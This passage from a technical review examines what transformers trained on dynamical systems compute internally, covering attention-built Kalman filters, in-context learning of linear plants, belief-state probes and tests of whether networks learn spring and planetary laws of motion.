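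| Attention and MLP, no position vectors | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Attention and MLP, learned position vectors | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Polynomial fitted to five measurements | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |

The attention errors are averages over ten training runs of networks with two-dimensional tokens. When the velocity is available, history adds little. When it isn't, the transformer with position vectors does about a thousand times better than the MLP. No MLP had access to all five measurements, so much of that advantage may come from the history rather than from attention. The polynomial is the only other model that used all five.

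The internal activations suggest how the network recovers the missing velocity. The same position occurs twice in each cycle, once in each direction, and attention added a different correction z in the two cases. Without position vectors, the attention weights were nearly equal, so z was close to an average of the window. Even an average carries information about velocity, because the residual path lets the network subtract it from the newest position. With samples 0.1 time units apart, the newest position minus the average of the last five is roughly 0.2 times the velocity. With position vectors, the network could weight each delay separately.

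The second plant, the Chafee–Infante equation, describes a quantity that reacts and diffuses along a line. Its long-run motion takes place on a two-dimensional surface, and the network received five readings from one point on the line. With two-dimensional tokens, the activations collapsed into a thickened curve, and some training runs did worse than an MLP without any history, although two dimensions should have been just enough. With three-dimensional tokens, the activations spread out into a surface on which the main modes of the solution varied smoothly. The five readings contained the information in both cases, but the narrower network could not unfold it into a surface.

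In the third experiment, the network predicted the flow past a cylinder from the velocity at a single point. The Reynolds number, which sets how the wake behaves, varied between runs. Without this number as an input, the network still predicted the next reading well, with a mean absolute error of at most about 0.023, but its activations for different Reynolds numbers overlapped. When Duthé and colleagues used the activations to reconstruct the whole velocity field, the error was 7.5 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for a network that received the Reynolds number. Predicting the next measurement well therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's activations encode the full state.

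The evidence about these predictors' internals comes from plots and regressions, none of which test whether editing h would change the prediction as expected.

### A Kalman filter built from attention

The Van der Pol networks reconstruct the state anew from each window. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2024) instead build a transformer that carries an explicit estimate of the state. They choose all the weights by hand, for a linear plant whose matrices they know.

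Each token contains a past estimate and the measurement that came with it. From every token in the window, the value matrix computes a candidate for the new estimate, using the Kalman filter's own update:

x̃(i) = (A − LC) x̂(i−1) + L y(i−1)

The newest candidate is the one the filter would choose. The attention weights depend on how far each candidate is from it:

weight of candidate i ∝ exp(−β ‖x̃(i) − x̃(t)‖²)

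This is Gaussian kernel smoothing, a standard statistical method that averages data points and gives nearby ones more weight. Ordinary attention scores are products of queries and keys, not distances, so Goel and Bartlett add all the pairwise products of a token's entries to the token. A squared distance is a sum of such products, so one matrix can turn two tokens into the required score. The network then averages the candidates and feeds the result back as part of the next token.

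The parameter β, called a temperature in the paper, controls how strongly the average favors candidates close to the newest one. Suppose the newest candidate is 1 and two older ones are 0.5 and 0. The output is 0.65 for β = 1, 0.96 for β = 10 and almost exactly 1 for β = 100. An old candidate close to the newest still gets a large weight, but it barely changes the average because the two values are nearly the same. The network therefore needs no position vectors. With a window of one token, there is nothing to average, and the network is exactly a Kalman filter.

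Goel and Bartlett show that averaging over H tokens moves the estimate by at most H/√(2eβ) in one step. This error feeds into later estimates, but A − LC shrinks it each time. The factor is 0.406 for the numerical plant, so the total error is at most 1/(1 − 0.406) ≈ 1.7 times the single-step bound. This guarantees that a 20-token filter stays within 0.1 of the Kalman estimate at all times if β is about 21,000, though a smaller β might well be enough.

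The proof is harder in closed loop because errors can compound and because the controller is nonlinear, so checking eigenvalues is not enough. Goel and Bartlett treat the difference between the average and the newest candidate as a small disturbance acting on an ordinary LQG loop. Since that loop is stable, a large enough β keeps the plant's state within any chosen distance of its path under LQG and brings the cost as close to the optimum as desired. Without noise, the state ends up in a small ball around zero but may not reach zero.

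One head is enough in this design, despite the sign restriction, but only because the network receives its own past estimates. For the numerical plant under control, each update multiplies the old estimate by −0.387, so repeated updates produce the alternating signs. The policy of AL-Sunni and colleagues does not receive its own past estimates, so it cannot use this construction.

Attention also does very little of the filtering here, because the value matrix already contains the gains and the softmax only has to avoid distorting the newest update. The proof holds for any stabilising gains, including those of H∞ control, which guards against worst-case disturbances. *Robust Filter Attention* (2025) gives attention a larger role by redesigning it as a state estimator, with weights that depend on how uncertain each past measurement has become under a model of the dynamics.

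### Depth and unknown plants

One layer is enough for Goel and Bartlett because they know the plant. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that must learn the plant from their context, using linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. The plants follow x(t) = W x(t−1) + noise, with no control and a fully measured state, and W differs between sequences.

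With a single state variable w, the obvious estimate is least squares:

ŵ = Σ x(i+1) x(i) / Σ x(i)²

Linear attention can compute both sums in one layer, but it cannot divide one by the other. It can only multiply by a fixed number, and no fixed number suits every plant. For noise of variance 1, the average of x² settles at 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.04 for w = 0.2 and 2.78 for w = 0.8. A layer that multiplies the average of x(i+1)x(i) by 1/1.04 estimates w correctly for the first plant but gives 2.13 for the second. Cole and colleagues also allow the layer to use the average of x², but even then its predictions can be exact for at most two values of w between 0 and 1. Over a range of plants, some error remains however long the context is.

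This is specific to data from a dynamical system. If the inputs were independent samples from one fixed distribution, their average square would be the same in every task. Training could then store the inverse of that average in the weights, and earlier work has shown that one layer is enough in that case.

Additional layers can carry out the division step by step. With several state variables, least squares requires a vector z that solves Xz = x(T), where X is the average of x xᵀ over the context. Each layer in the construction of Cole and colleagues performs one step of Richardson iteration,

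z ← z + α (x(T) − Xz),

which corrects z by a fraction α of the remaining error. About log T layers bring the prediction error down to the order of log(T)/T for a context of length T, close to the usual rate for least squares.

The lower bound is narrower than "depth separation" in the paper's title might suggest. Cole and colleagues prove it only for one state variable and a restricted set of weights, and they leave open whether some fixed number of layers greater than one would be enough. The bound also does not cover softmax, which also divides, but by a sum of exponentials rather than a sum of squares.

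### Robot mechanics with hand-set weights

Transformer layers can be constructed to perform two textbook robot-arm calculations exactly. In *Screw Attention*, Magassouba (2026) designs a layer with one token per link of the arm. The layer also receives the relative position and orientation of every pair of links, which it uses to convert velocities and forces from one link's coordinates to another's. These transforms come from a model of the robot, so the network does not have to learn them.

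The first calculation is the velocity recursion, which gives the motion of each link as the sum of the motions of all the joints between it and the base. In an arm that moves in a plane and whose three joints turn at 1, 2 and 0.5 radians per second, the last link turns at 3.5. An attention head that weights the three joints equally gets their average, 1.17, because softmax weights add up to one. Magassouba's layer has a gate that multiplies this average by the number of joints to recover the sum. With three non-zero weights set by hand, the layer matched the recursion to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ on five robot structures.

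The second is the Jacobian-transpose law, which converts a desired force at the hand into a torque at each joint:

τ = JᵀF

For a hand to push with 10 N at right angles to the arm, a joint half a metre away must supply 5 N·m of torque. An attention head carries the force from the hand back to every joint, and the output layer extracts the part that turns the joint. The version with manually set weights was accurate to within 10⁻⁹.

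Computing the torques for a desired motion takes three layers, because accelerations depend on velocities and forces depend on accelerations. A longer arm doesn't need more layers, since each link can attend directly to all the joints before it. The policies Magassouba trained have only two layers.

### Possible and learned computations

The sign restriction holds for any weights that training finds, which is why Duthé and colleagues could predict the failure on the soft spring. A construction, by contrast, shows only that suitable weights exist. Goel and Bartlett study what a transformer can represent, and explicitly leave what it learns and how well it generalises for future work.

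Training could fail to find their solution for several reasons. The loss doesn't favor an explicit estimate over equivalent weights on a window. A β in the thousands requires unusually large attention scores, and gradient descent may converge to a less exact solution. The data may not require the full computation, as with the cylinder flow, where a network predicted well without separating the Reynolds numbers. Duthé and colleagues also found that attention patterns could differ between training runs on the same system.

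Magassouba's trained policies show that a layer can receive the information needed for a computation without the policy making much use of it. In one task, an arm had to turn a payload to a given orientation. The policy succeeded 99.2% of the time when trained with the correct transforms between links, but only 2.7% when trained with the transforms assigned to the wrong pairs of links. This shows that the geometry was essential, but not that the policy computes the velocity recursion. In a second task, inserting a peg into a socket, the layer also received every link's inertia and the operations needed to turn motion into force. Swapping the inertias between links barely changed the trained policy's actions.

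## Whether trained transformers hold an estimate of the hidden state

Goel and Bartlett chose their transformer's weights so that it would produce a Kalman estimate. Ordinary training does not guarantee one. However, in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-layer linear network without attention can end up with the Kalman estimate in its hidden layer when trained only to predict measurements, without receiving the state or the plant's equations. The theorem does not cover transformers, but it identifies the conditions that force a predictor to estimate the state, some of which fail for a transformer.

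### What prediction forces a linear network to learn

The network's input z lists a fixed number of recent measurements and actions. A matrix G₁ compresses this list into a short hidden vector, and a second matrix G₂ turns the hidden vector into predictions of the next few measurements:

ŷ = G₂ G₁ z

Training minimises the squared prediction error on one long recording of a linear plant driven by random actions. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian noise and a plant whose state does not grow exponentially, which rules out the numerical plant and its factor of 1.2. With A = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, the filter gain is 0.538, and each step multiplies the old estimate by A − LC = 0.362. Written as weights on the past, the Kalman estimate is

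x̂(t) = 0.538 y(t−1) + 0.195 y(t−2) + … + u(t−1) + 0.362 u(t−2) + …

G₁ should learn these weights. If the network predicts two measurements ahead, G₂ should contain 1 and 0.9, because the second measurement is on average 0.9 times the estimated state.

The first of the proof's three steps bounds the error from using a limited stretch of history. Because z includes past actions, this error shrinks with powers of A − LC. In the example, ten steps leave 0.362¹⁰, or about 0.00004, of the old estimate unaccounted for.

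The second step concerns the shape of the loss, which is not convex because it depends on a product of two matrices. In the smallest case, the loss is (1 − g₂g₁)². It is zero whenever g₂g₁ = 1, for example at g₁ = g₂ = 1 or at g₁ = 2 and g₂ = ½. The only other point with zero gradient is g₁ = g₂ = 0, where increasing both weights lowers the loss. Sattar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the full loss too has only global minima and saddle points with a downhill direction. Gradient descent usually does well on such a loss. But the known convergence guarantees are for unconstrained problems, and the theorem limits the size of the weights, so it describes the best network, which training may not find.

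The last step deals with finite data, where the error of the estimate falls roughly as one over the square root of the recording's length. This requires the hidden vector to have as many entries as the plant has state variables, and the predicted measurements to depend, together, on every state variable. A network that predicts only a pendulum's next angle has to compute one number, a particular mixture of angle and velocity. If it has to predict the next two angles, it generally needs both angle and velocity. A controller with one motor also has to compute only one number.

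Showing that this network uses its estimate requires no intervention, because every prediction passes through the hidden vector, which has no spare entries that could hold unused information. The same argument does not apply to a transformer, because its residual stream is usually much wider than the plant's state and its later layers can still attend to earlier measurements.

In simulations, Sattar and colleagues fitted a linear map from the trained hidden vector to the Kalman estimate and measured R², the share of the estimate's variance that the map explains. The average R² was at least 0.998 for random plants with four state variables, about 0.995 for an underwater vehicle with eight and 0.98 for an aircraft with ten, though it was only 0.82 to 0.84 for the aircraft's worst variable. They also searched for the best hidden size on the random plants. The average loss was lowest at four,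 the true number of state variables, but it was almost the same at seven (0.618 versus 0.621, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 over ten runs), so the search can hardly identify the true number.

The test may also have been easier than it looks, because every input in the test recording followed the same slowly growing sine wave. A linear plant's steady response to one sine wave lies in a plane, however many state variables it has, so even a poor representation might have fitted most of the motion. Scoring an untrained first layer on the same recording would show how much of the fit is due to the simple input.

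### Changes of coordinates

The theorem recovers the Kalman estimate only up to a similarity transformation, because different hidden states can produce the same predictions. In the scalar loss above, all pairs with g₂g₁ = 1 are equivalent in this way. For example, going from (1, 1) to (2, ½) doubles the hidden value and halves the weight that reads it out, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

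The same can happen in a controller. Suppose a network implements the LQG controller of the numerical plant but stores twice the estimate:

| | Stores x̂ | Stores 2x̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor per step without control, A | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Effect of the action, B | 1 | 2 |
| Readout, C | 1 | 0.5 |
| Filter gain, L | 0.794 | 1.59 |
| LQR gain, K | 0.794 | 0.397 |
| Factor for the estimation error, A − LC | 0.406 | 0.406 |
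| Weight of the newest measurement in the action, −KL | −0.630 | −0.630 |

The second network is an exact LQG controller, but 0.794 does not appear in its weights. The two gains depend on the units in which the network stores its estimate, while the factors per step and the weights on past measurements do not. With several state variables, the factors per step become the eigenvalues of the corresponding matrices, which also stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates.

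A probe helps because it converts activations into the plant's units. The action should then change by −0.794 for each unit increase in the estimate, however the network stores that estimate.

Two networks can hold the same information about the state even though their individual neurons represent different quantities. One network might keep a pendulum's angle p in one neuron and its velocity v in another, while a second network keeps p + v and p − v. A later layer in the second network can recover the velocity by halving the difference between the two neurons. But each of those neurons correlates with both angle and velocity, and deleting either neuron damages the network's estimate of both. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlations researchers have found between single neurons and joint movements in walking robots.

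### Looking for what survives

If coordinates are arbitrary, it makes sense to compare several trained networks and look for what they share. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers on a chain that jumps at random between four states, with the current state given as a token. The runs differed only in their random seeds, but the final weights had almost nothing in common. Schiffman then searched each network's 64-dimensional activation space for directions along which the activations vary a lot and the output is sensitive to changes.

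In each network, this gave a three-dimensional subspace, which Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. Removing it reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting the other 61 dimensions instead left accuracy unchanged. The three cores were nearly orthogonal, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1, but after a linear change of coordinates their contents had average correlations near 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the next point in each core from the current one. Its eigenvalues closely matched those of the chain's transition matrix, excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every transition matrix has.

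The interventions are good evidence that these networks use the cores. The other two findings are less surprising than they seem. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 3/64, or 0.05, so we would expect the cores to be nearly orthogonal if each run's directions were random. The eigenvalues would match even if a core stored only the current token. If four tokens sit at the corners of any tetrahedron, the average next position is a linear function of the current one, and the eigenvalues of that function come from the chain. The task also had no hidden state, so it does not test whether a transformer estimates one.

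Schiffman's search borrows an idea from control theory, where engineers simplify a model by discarding internal directions that the inputs barely move or that barely affect the outputs. A matrix called the controllability Gramian measures how strongly the inputs move each direction, and another, the observability Gramian, measures how strongly each direction moves the outputs. Doubling a single internal variable multiplies the first by four and divides the second by four. Their product stays the same, and so do the square roots of its eigenvalues, which are called the Hankel singular values.

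Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, proposes using two Gramians to find the important internal modes of a trained network. The method linearises the network around one input, builds the Gramians from the derivatives and ranks neurons by how much they contribute to the leading modes. Moon demonstrates it on two tiny feedforward networks and leaves transformers for future work.

The first network has one input, one output and four hidden neurons. Its only nonzero Hankel singular value is 0.288, which is the slope of the output with respect to the input. With a single input, the leading mode always points in the direction the input moves the neurons, so the ranking does not reflect how much each neuron matters to the output. The top-ranked neuron is in the first layer, where Moon's observability measure is zero by construction. In the second network, moving the input into a region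 where the neurons saturate cut the leading singular value from 0.198 to 0.060 and changed which neurons dominated. A ranking for a pole-balancing network near the upright position might similarly fail once the pole has tipped far over. The singular values are more promising than the neuron ranking because a similarity transformation changes the ranking but leaves the singular values the same.

### Transformers that predict like a Kalman filter

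For transformers and plants with a hidden state, a first kind of evidence comes from comparing outputs. Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, trained networks of the GPT-2 design on randomly generated linear plants, with a new plant for every training example. Each plant had eight state variables and one sensor. The context contained the plant's matrices and noise levels, followed by up to 40 measurements. What the sensor measured changed at random at every step:

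y(t) = h(t) x(t) + noise

The network received h(t), a list of eight weights, and had to predict y(t). Akram and Vikalo compared its predictions with those of a Kalman filter and of regression methods that ignore the plant's motion. As the context grew, the predictions of the 32-layer network approached the Kalman filter's. Withholding the noise levels made little difference. Also withholding the matrix A made the predictions look more like those of gradient descent, but they were still close to the Kalman filter's for plants with only two state variables.

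A repeat of the experiment added control inputs, giving the network the input matrix B and a random eight-dimensional action at each step. The network's predictions again stayed close to the Kalman filter's. The actions did not depend on the measurements, so this result shows that the network can account for known actions but does not test it in a feedback loop.

Network size had a large effect. Akram and Vikalo measured the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of several standard methods on a nonlinear plant with two state variables. These methods included the extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly linearises the plant around its current estimate, and the particle filter, which tracks many simulated guesses at once.

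| Layers | Extended Kalman filter | Particle filter | Gradient descent | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.028 | 0.990 | 0.266 | 0.748 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.245 |
| 16 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.427 | 0.319 |

The gradient descent column uses a learning rate of 0.01, and the ridge column uses a regularisation strength of 0.01. The one-layer network came closest to gradient descent, and the 16-layer network came closest to the particle filter.

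The changing sensor makes these matches more informative than a fixed one would. A network that predicts well for any h(t) can output any weighted sum of the state variables, so one could recover the whole state estimate by choosing h(t) to select each variable in turn. But this argument is weaker for a transformer, as with Wentworth's version of the regulator theorem, because a transformer still has every past measurement when it receives h(t). It can compute the right weights on those measurements for that particular h(t) without first computing the state estimate.

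Akram and Vikalo also trained a network to output the state, and its estimates also approached the Kalman filter's. Because that network was trained on the true states, the result shows that a transformer can compute the estimate, but not that one trained only for prediction does so. They compared only outputs and used no probes or interventions, so "implicit" in their title is best read as describing behaviour.

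### Beliefs about hidden states

Researchers have looked inside transformers more often when the hidden state takes only a few values. The counterpart of the Kalman estimate is then a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) describes a machine that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit.

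Different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. An observer who has seen a 1 and then a 0 gives equal odds to a 0 or a 1 coming next, and so does an observer who knows that the random bit is next. But they disagree about the symbol after that. The first should expect a 1 with probability 0.75, while the second is certain it will be a 0. A signal inside a network that separates these two cases must therefore encode more than the prediction for the next symbol.

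The experiment used another process, with three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear regression from the final layer's 64-dimensional activations to these beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal, although the detail was missing early in training. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. They did not intervene on the activations.

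In this process, unlike the machine above, each belief gives different next-token probabilities. An accurate predictor has to distinguish all the beliefs just to produce its output, so the fractal may partly reflect the network preparing that output. The post also mentions other experiments in which the beliefs were poorly represented in the final layer and spread over earlier ones, and suggests that the network discards differences between beliefs once they no longer affect the next token. If that is right, anyone probing a controller should examine the layers before the last one, because choosing an action may require even less information than predicting the next token.

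A small transformer can also make predictions without keeping a running belief. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer, one-head network on a process with three hidden states, and its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens. They derived the best linear rule for predicting the next token from the last eight and fitted a probe that reads those eight tokens from the activations. Combining the rule and the probe almost exactly reproduced the network's own output matrix. The network appears to gather recent observations and apply fixed weights to them, like the LQG controller with the estimate eliminated. A belief probe might still score well on this network, since the belief depends mostly on the same recent tokens.

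### Separate beliefs for the two sides of a feedback loop

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to control by studying two simple agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a random machine with a small memory, and its output is the other's input, much as a controller's action goes to the plant and the plant's measurement returns to the controller. A transformer reads the record of both outputs and learns to predict what comes next.

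Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the two agents' memories start out independent, an observer of the loop needs only a separate belief about each, not a joint belief with a probability for every combination. The observer sees everything that the agents exchange, so learning one agent's memory would reveal nothing more about the other's. If each agent has three memory states and the second can take three actions, separate beliefs require 10 numbers and a joint belief requires 26.

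The trained transformers kept a separate belief about each agent. Linear probes on the final layer recovered each belief with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs lay in different subspaces. In another experiment, with up to five agents connected through a hub, the number of dimensions used grew in proportion to the number of agents. For three or more agents, a joint representation would have needed between 2.5 and 11 times as many dimensions.

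They then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, left the other belief alone, and calculated what an ideal observer with this pair of beliefs would predict. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the ideal observer's. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's score because it tests a specific numerical consequence of changing the belief. However, the edit did not work for every process they tried, and the experiment tested only the next prediction, not whether the network would update the edited belief correctly over later steps.

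Omitting one agent's outputs from the record made the task harder. In one set of processes, the ideal observer's belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the two memories were no longer independent given what the observer could see. The transformer's activations needed an average of 27 dimensions to capture 95% of their variance, up from 16. A network given a plant's measurements but not the controller's actions has a similar problem, because it must infer both the actions and the plant's state.

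These transformers observe a feedback loop, but their predictions never reach the agents in it, and training does not reward the models for steering anything. The result makes it plausible that a transformer controller would track the plant separately from other parts of the loop, and the same intervention would test whether it does.

### How much a successful probe can show

In the numerical plant, a probe can predict the Kalman estimate well even if the network does no filtering. Under LQG control, the newest measurement explains 91% of the variance of the Kalman estimate, and the newest two explain almost 99%. A probe with an R² of 0.95 could therefore be reading two raw measurements that the network has copied to the last token. The probe is evidence of filtering only if it recovers the small remainder that the newest measurements don't explain. The same problem arises in nonlinear plants,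 where a few successive measurements can determine the hidden state through delay embedding, as in the single-layer models of Duthé and colleagues.

An untrained network is another useful baseline, because random weights also mix and preserve information about the input. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a network that models a game, and the quantities to decode include the player's vertical position, velocity and rotation angle. In one version, training also rewarded the network for making some of these quantities easy to decode with a linear probe. This was the only version in which the quantities left out of the reward were easier to decode than from an untrained network. With ordinary training, a probe might still have recovered them to some extent, but that would have been little evidence of what the network had learned.

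Shuffled labels are a weaker safeguard because they only measure a probe's capacity. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a nonlinear control probe to predict shuffled targets from the true physical state. A probe that only subtracts two angles would easily beat this control, because the relation it uses holds in the unshuffled data.

A probe's success can have a simpler explanation than the one being tested, as a search for numerical derivatives inside ODEFormer shows. ODEFormer is a transformer with 86 million parameters that reads a trajectory and writes down a differential equation that could have produced it. Preliminary work from AI Safety Camp, a programme for part-time research projects, examined whether the model first estimates the derivative from neighbouring data points. One attention head focused on the steep part of S-shaped growth curves, and linear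 probes could predict when the slope was greatest, but not accurately how steep it was at that point. An S-shaped curve of this kind is steepest when it reaches half its final height, so a network could find that moment without computing a derivative. No one tested the derivative idea by changing the relevant activations.

Even when a network computes the quantity, later layers may not use it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of several types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The number of open brackets is a natural part of the hidden state, and on harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of it correlated with the true value at 0.67. Removing the directions the probe found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to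 the matching bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when attention to a random position was blocked.

The network may still use the number of open brackets. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues edited the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and found that the decoded directions help guide attention to the right bracket. Their first intervention removed information from the residual stream at a place where the network may no longer have needed it. A similar intervention on a controller could also miss a state estimate that the network had already turned into an action.

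Ablation, too, can miss a quantity that is represented redundantly, and this redundancy may grow during training. Schiffman also trained transformers to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 53. With continued training, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, as the networks spread the same computation over more equivalent copies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but disabling the network required removing many more dimensions.

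## Whether trained transformers hold the law of motion

Predicting a plant's next state requires its law of motion as well as an estimate of its current position and velocity. A network might hold this law narrowly, as an update rule that carries one particular plant from one step to the next, or broadly, as something like Newton's law of gravitation, from which one can derive the update rule for any sun and planet. Researchers have looked for both in transformers trained to predict the motion of springs and planets.

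### Three ways to advance a spring

A mass on a spring, with position x and velocity v, obeys

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −ω² x − 2γ v,

where ω sets the frequency and γ the damping. If the matrix A collects these coefficients, multiplying the state by the matrix exponential of AΔt advances it exactly by a time Δt. Without damping, and with θ = ωΔt, this matrix is

exp(AΔt) = [ cos θ, (sin θ)/ω ; −ω sin θ, cos θ ],

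where the semicolon separates the two rows.

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers “Do” Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity of undamped springs from past values. The networks had one to five layers, one attention head per layer and between 2 and 32 dimensions. The frequency and time step varied between sequences and were not part of the input, so the input gave the state directly but not the dynamics.

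The study considers three methods that the networks might use: the matrix exponential, a Taylor expansion that approximates it by the first few terms of the series 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + …, and a linear multistep method that combines the rates of change at several past steps. If ω = 2, Δt = 0.5 and the mass is at rest at x = 1, the matrix exponential gives the exact next state, a position of 0.540 and a velocity of −1.683. A Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.500 and −1.667, and one that stops at the first power gives 1 and −2.

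Each method requires the network to work out a different quantity from the context. Kantamneni and colleagues call this quantity the method's intermediate. It is exp(AΔt) for the matrix exponential, AΔt for the multistep method and (AΔt)³ for the Taylor expansion.

### Four criteria for a method

Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on an easier task, predicting y = wx when the slope w changes from sequence to sequence. The natural approach is to compute w first, but a network doesn't have to. Given one earlier pair (x₁, y₁), it could compute the slope y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂, or it could get the same answer from (x₂/x₁)y₁ without ever computing w.

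If a network uses a method, a probe should be able to read the method's intermediate from the network's hidden states, and networks that encode the intermediate better should predict better. These two criteria are only correlational. The third uses a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from the intermediate, and measures how much of the hidden state's variance the intermediate explains. In the fourth, an intervention, the researcher replaces the hidden state with the one the reverse probe gives for a different value of the intermediate, and the network's predictions should change as the formula requires.

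On the slope task, an edit meant to set every slope to 0.5 worked in 4 of 25 networks, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that seemed to store the square of the slope, w², the edit produced slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as expected, since both have the same square.

For the springs, the matrix exponential scored highest or tied for highest on every criterion:

| Undamped / damped | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
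|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate readable (best R²) | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Hidden-state variance explained (best) | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of networks passing the intervention | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

The last row reports a weak test, which a network passes if it still beats a constant guess after its hidden state is replaced with a reconstruction from the intermediate. For the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks passed. A stricter test changed Δt in the intermediate and checked whether the network then predicted as if its data had the new time step. Edits based on the matrix exponential came closest to producing this effect, even in a network chosen because the rival intermediates explained it unusually well. Changing ω gave similar results.

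The evidence is much weaker for damped springs. All three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the hidden states' variance, and the study reports no intervention scores. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that these networks may use some other method, that decaying motion may demand less precision, or that the extra parameter may be harder to encode. They had also shortened the time step to at most a thirteenth of a cycle. At that spacing, a third-order Taylor expansion for an undamped spring misses the next position by at most about 0.2% of the starting displacement, so a network would gain little accuracy from the exact method.

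### Rivals that the criteria leave standing

The three intermediates are hard to tell apart because each is a function of ω and Δt. Without damping, for example, (AΔt)³ is AΔt multiplied by −θ². Over the training range, any one of them almost always determines the other two, so a sufficiently flexible probe would find all three in a network that computes only one. Kantamneni and colleagues checked for this by building artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. In these states, the other two intermediates got scores for readability and explained variance close to those in the real networks, so their moderate scores in the real networks need no separate explanation.

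However, the alternatives were weak to begin with. The undamped springs had time steps of up to a full cycle, and at θ = 3 a third-order Taylor expansion puts a mass released from x = 1 at −3.5 instead of the correct −0.99. Accurate predictions at such steps are therefore enough to rule out this expansion, without examining the network's internals.

A stronger rival is the two-step rule

x(t+1) = 2 cos θ · x(t) − x(t−1),

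which holds exactly for any time step, and for the velocity as well. It is the undamped form of the rule that Duthé and colleagues used to predict when a single attention head would fail. Its only intermediate is cos θ, which is also an entry of the matrix exponential. A network that used this rule would contain part of the matrix exponential. If a researcher edited its hidden states to match a new Δt, cos θ would change too, and the predictions would shift in the right direction. The four criteria could therefore mistake this rule for the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that their networks may use other methods alongside it.

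A different edit would distinguish the matrix exponential from the two-step rule. Changing ω from 2 to 1 and Δt from 0.5 to 1 leaves θ, and therefore cos θ, unchanged, but it raises the weight of the current velocity in the matrix exponential's formula for the next position from 0.421 to 0.841. For a mass passing through x = 0 at speed 1, a network using the matrix exponential should double its predicted position after the edit, while one using the two-step rule should not change its prediction.

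Even a network that uses the matrix exponential may not encode anything about springs in general. Without noise, two successive transitions are normally enough to solve for the matrix's four entries, whatever the plant is, so the network could have fitted those entries to the context by regression. This explanation fits one of the study's more surprising results, that a transformer trained only on damped springs that oscillate also predicted heavily damped springs that return to rest without oscillating. In both cases the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one, although the textbook solutions look quite different.

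### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

Testing whether a network has learned a general law requires checking whether it can apply what it learned to something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this for planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a transformer with 109 million parameters and ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets and a sun of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. The network received only positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next positions with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

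Their inductive bias probe tests how the trained network generalises from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers choose a random linear function of this state, compute its value at 100 points and fine-tune a copy of the network on those values. They repeat this for 100 functions and collect every copy's predictions on new orbits. If the network organises orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy should make nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different predictions for orbits in different states. The researchers compare the results with those of an oracle that receives the true state.

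The network did poorly. Its copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true force vectors, and the predictions for the rest were poor. They then used force magnitudes from 10,000 simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the network's predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the sun's and r the distance between them. One search returned

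F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂).

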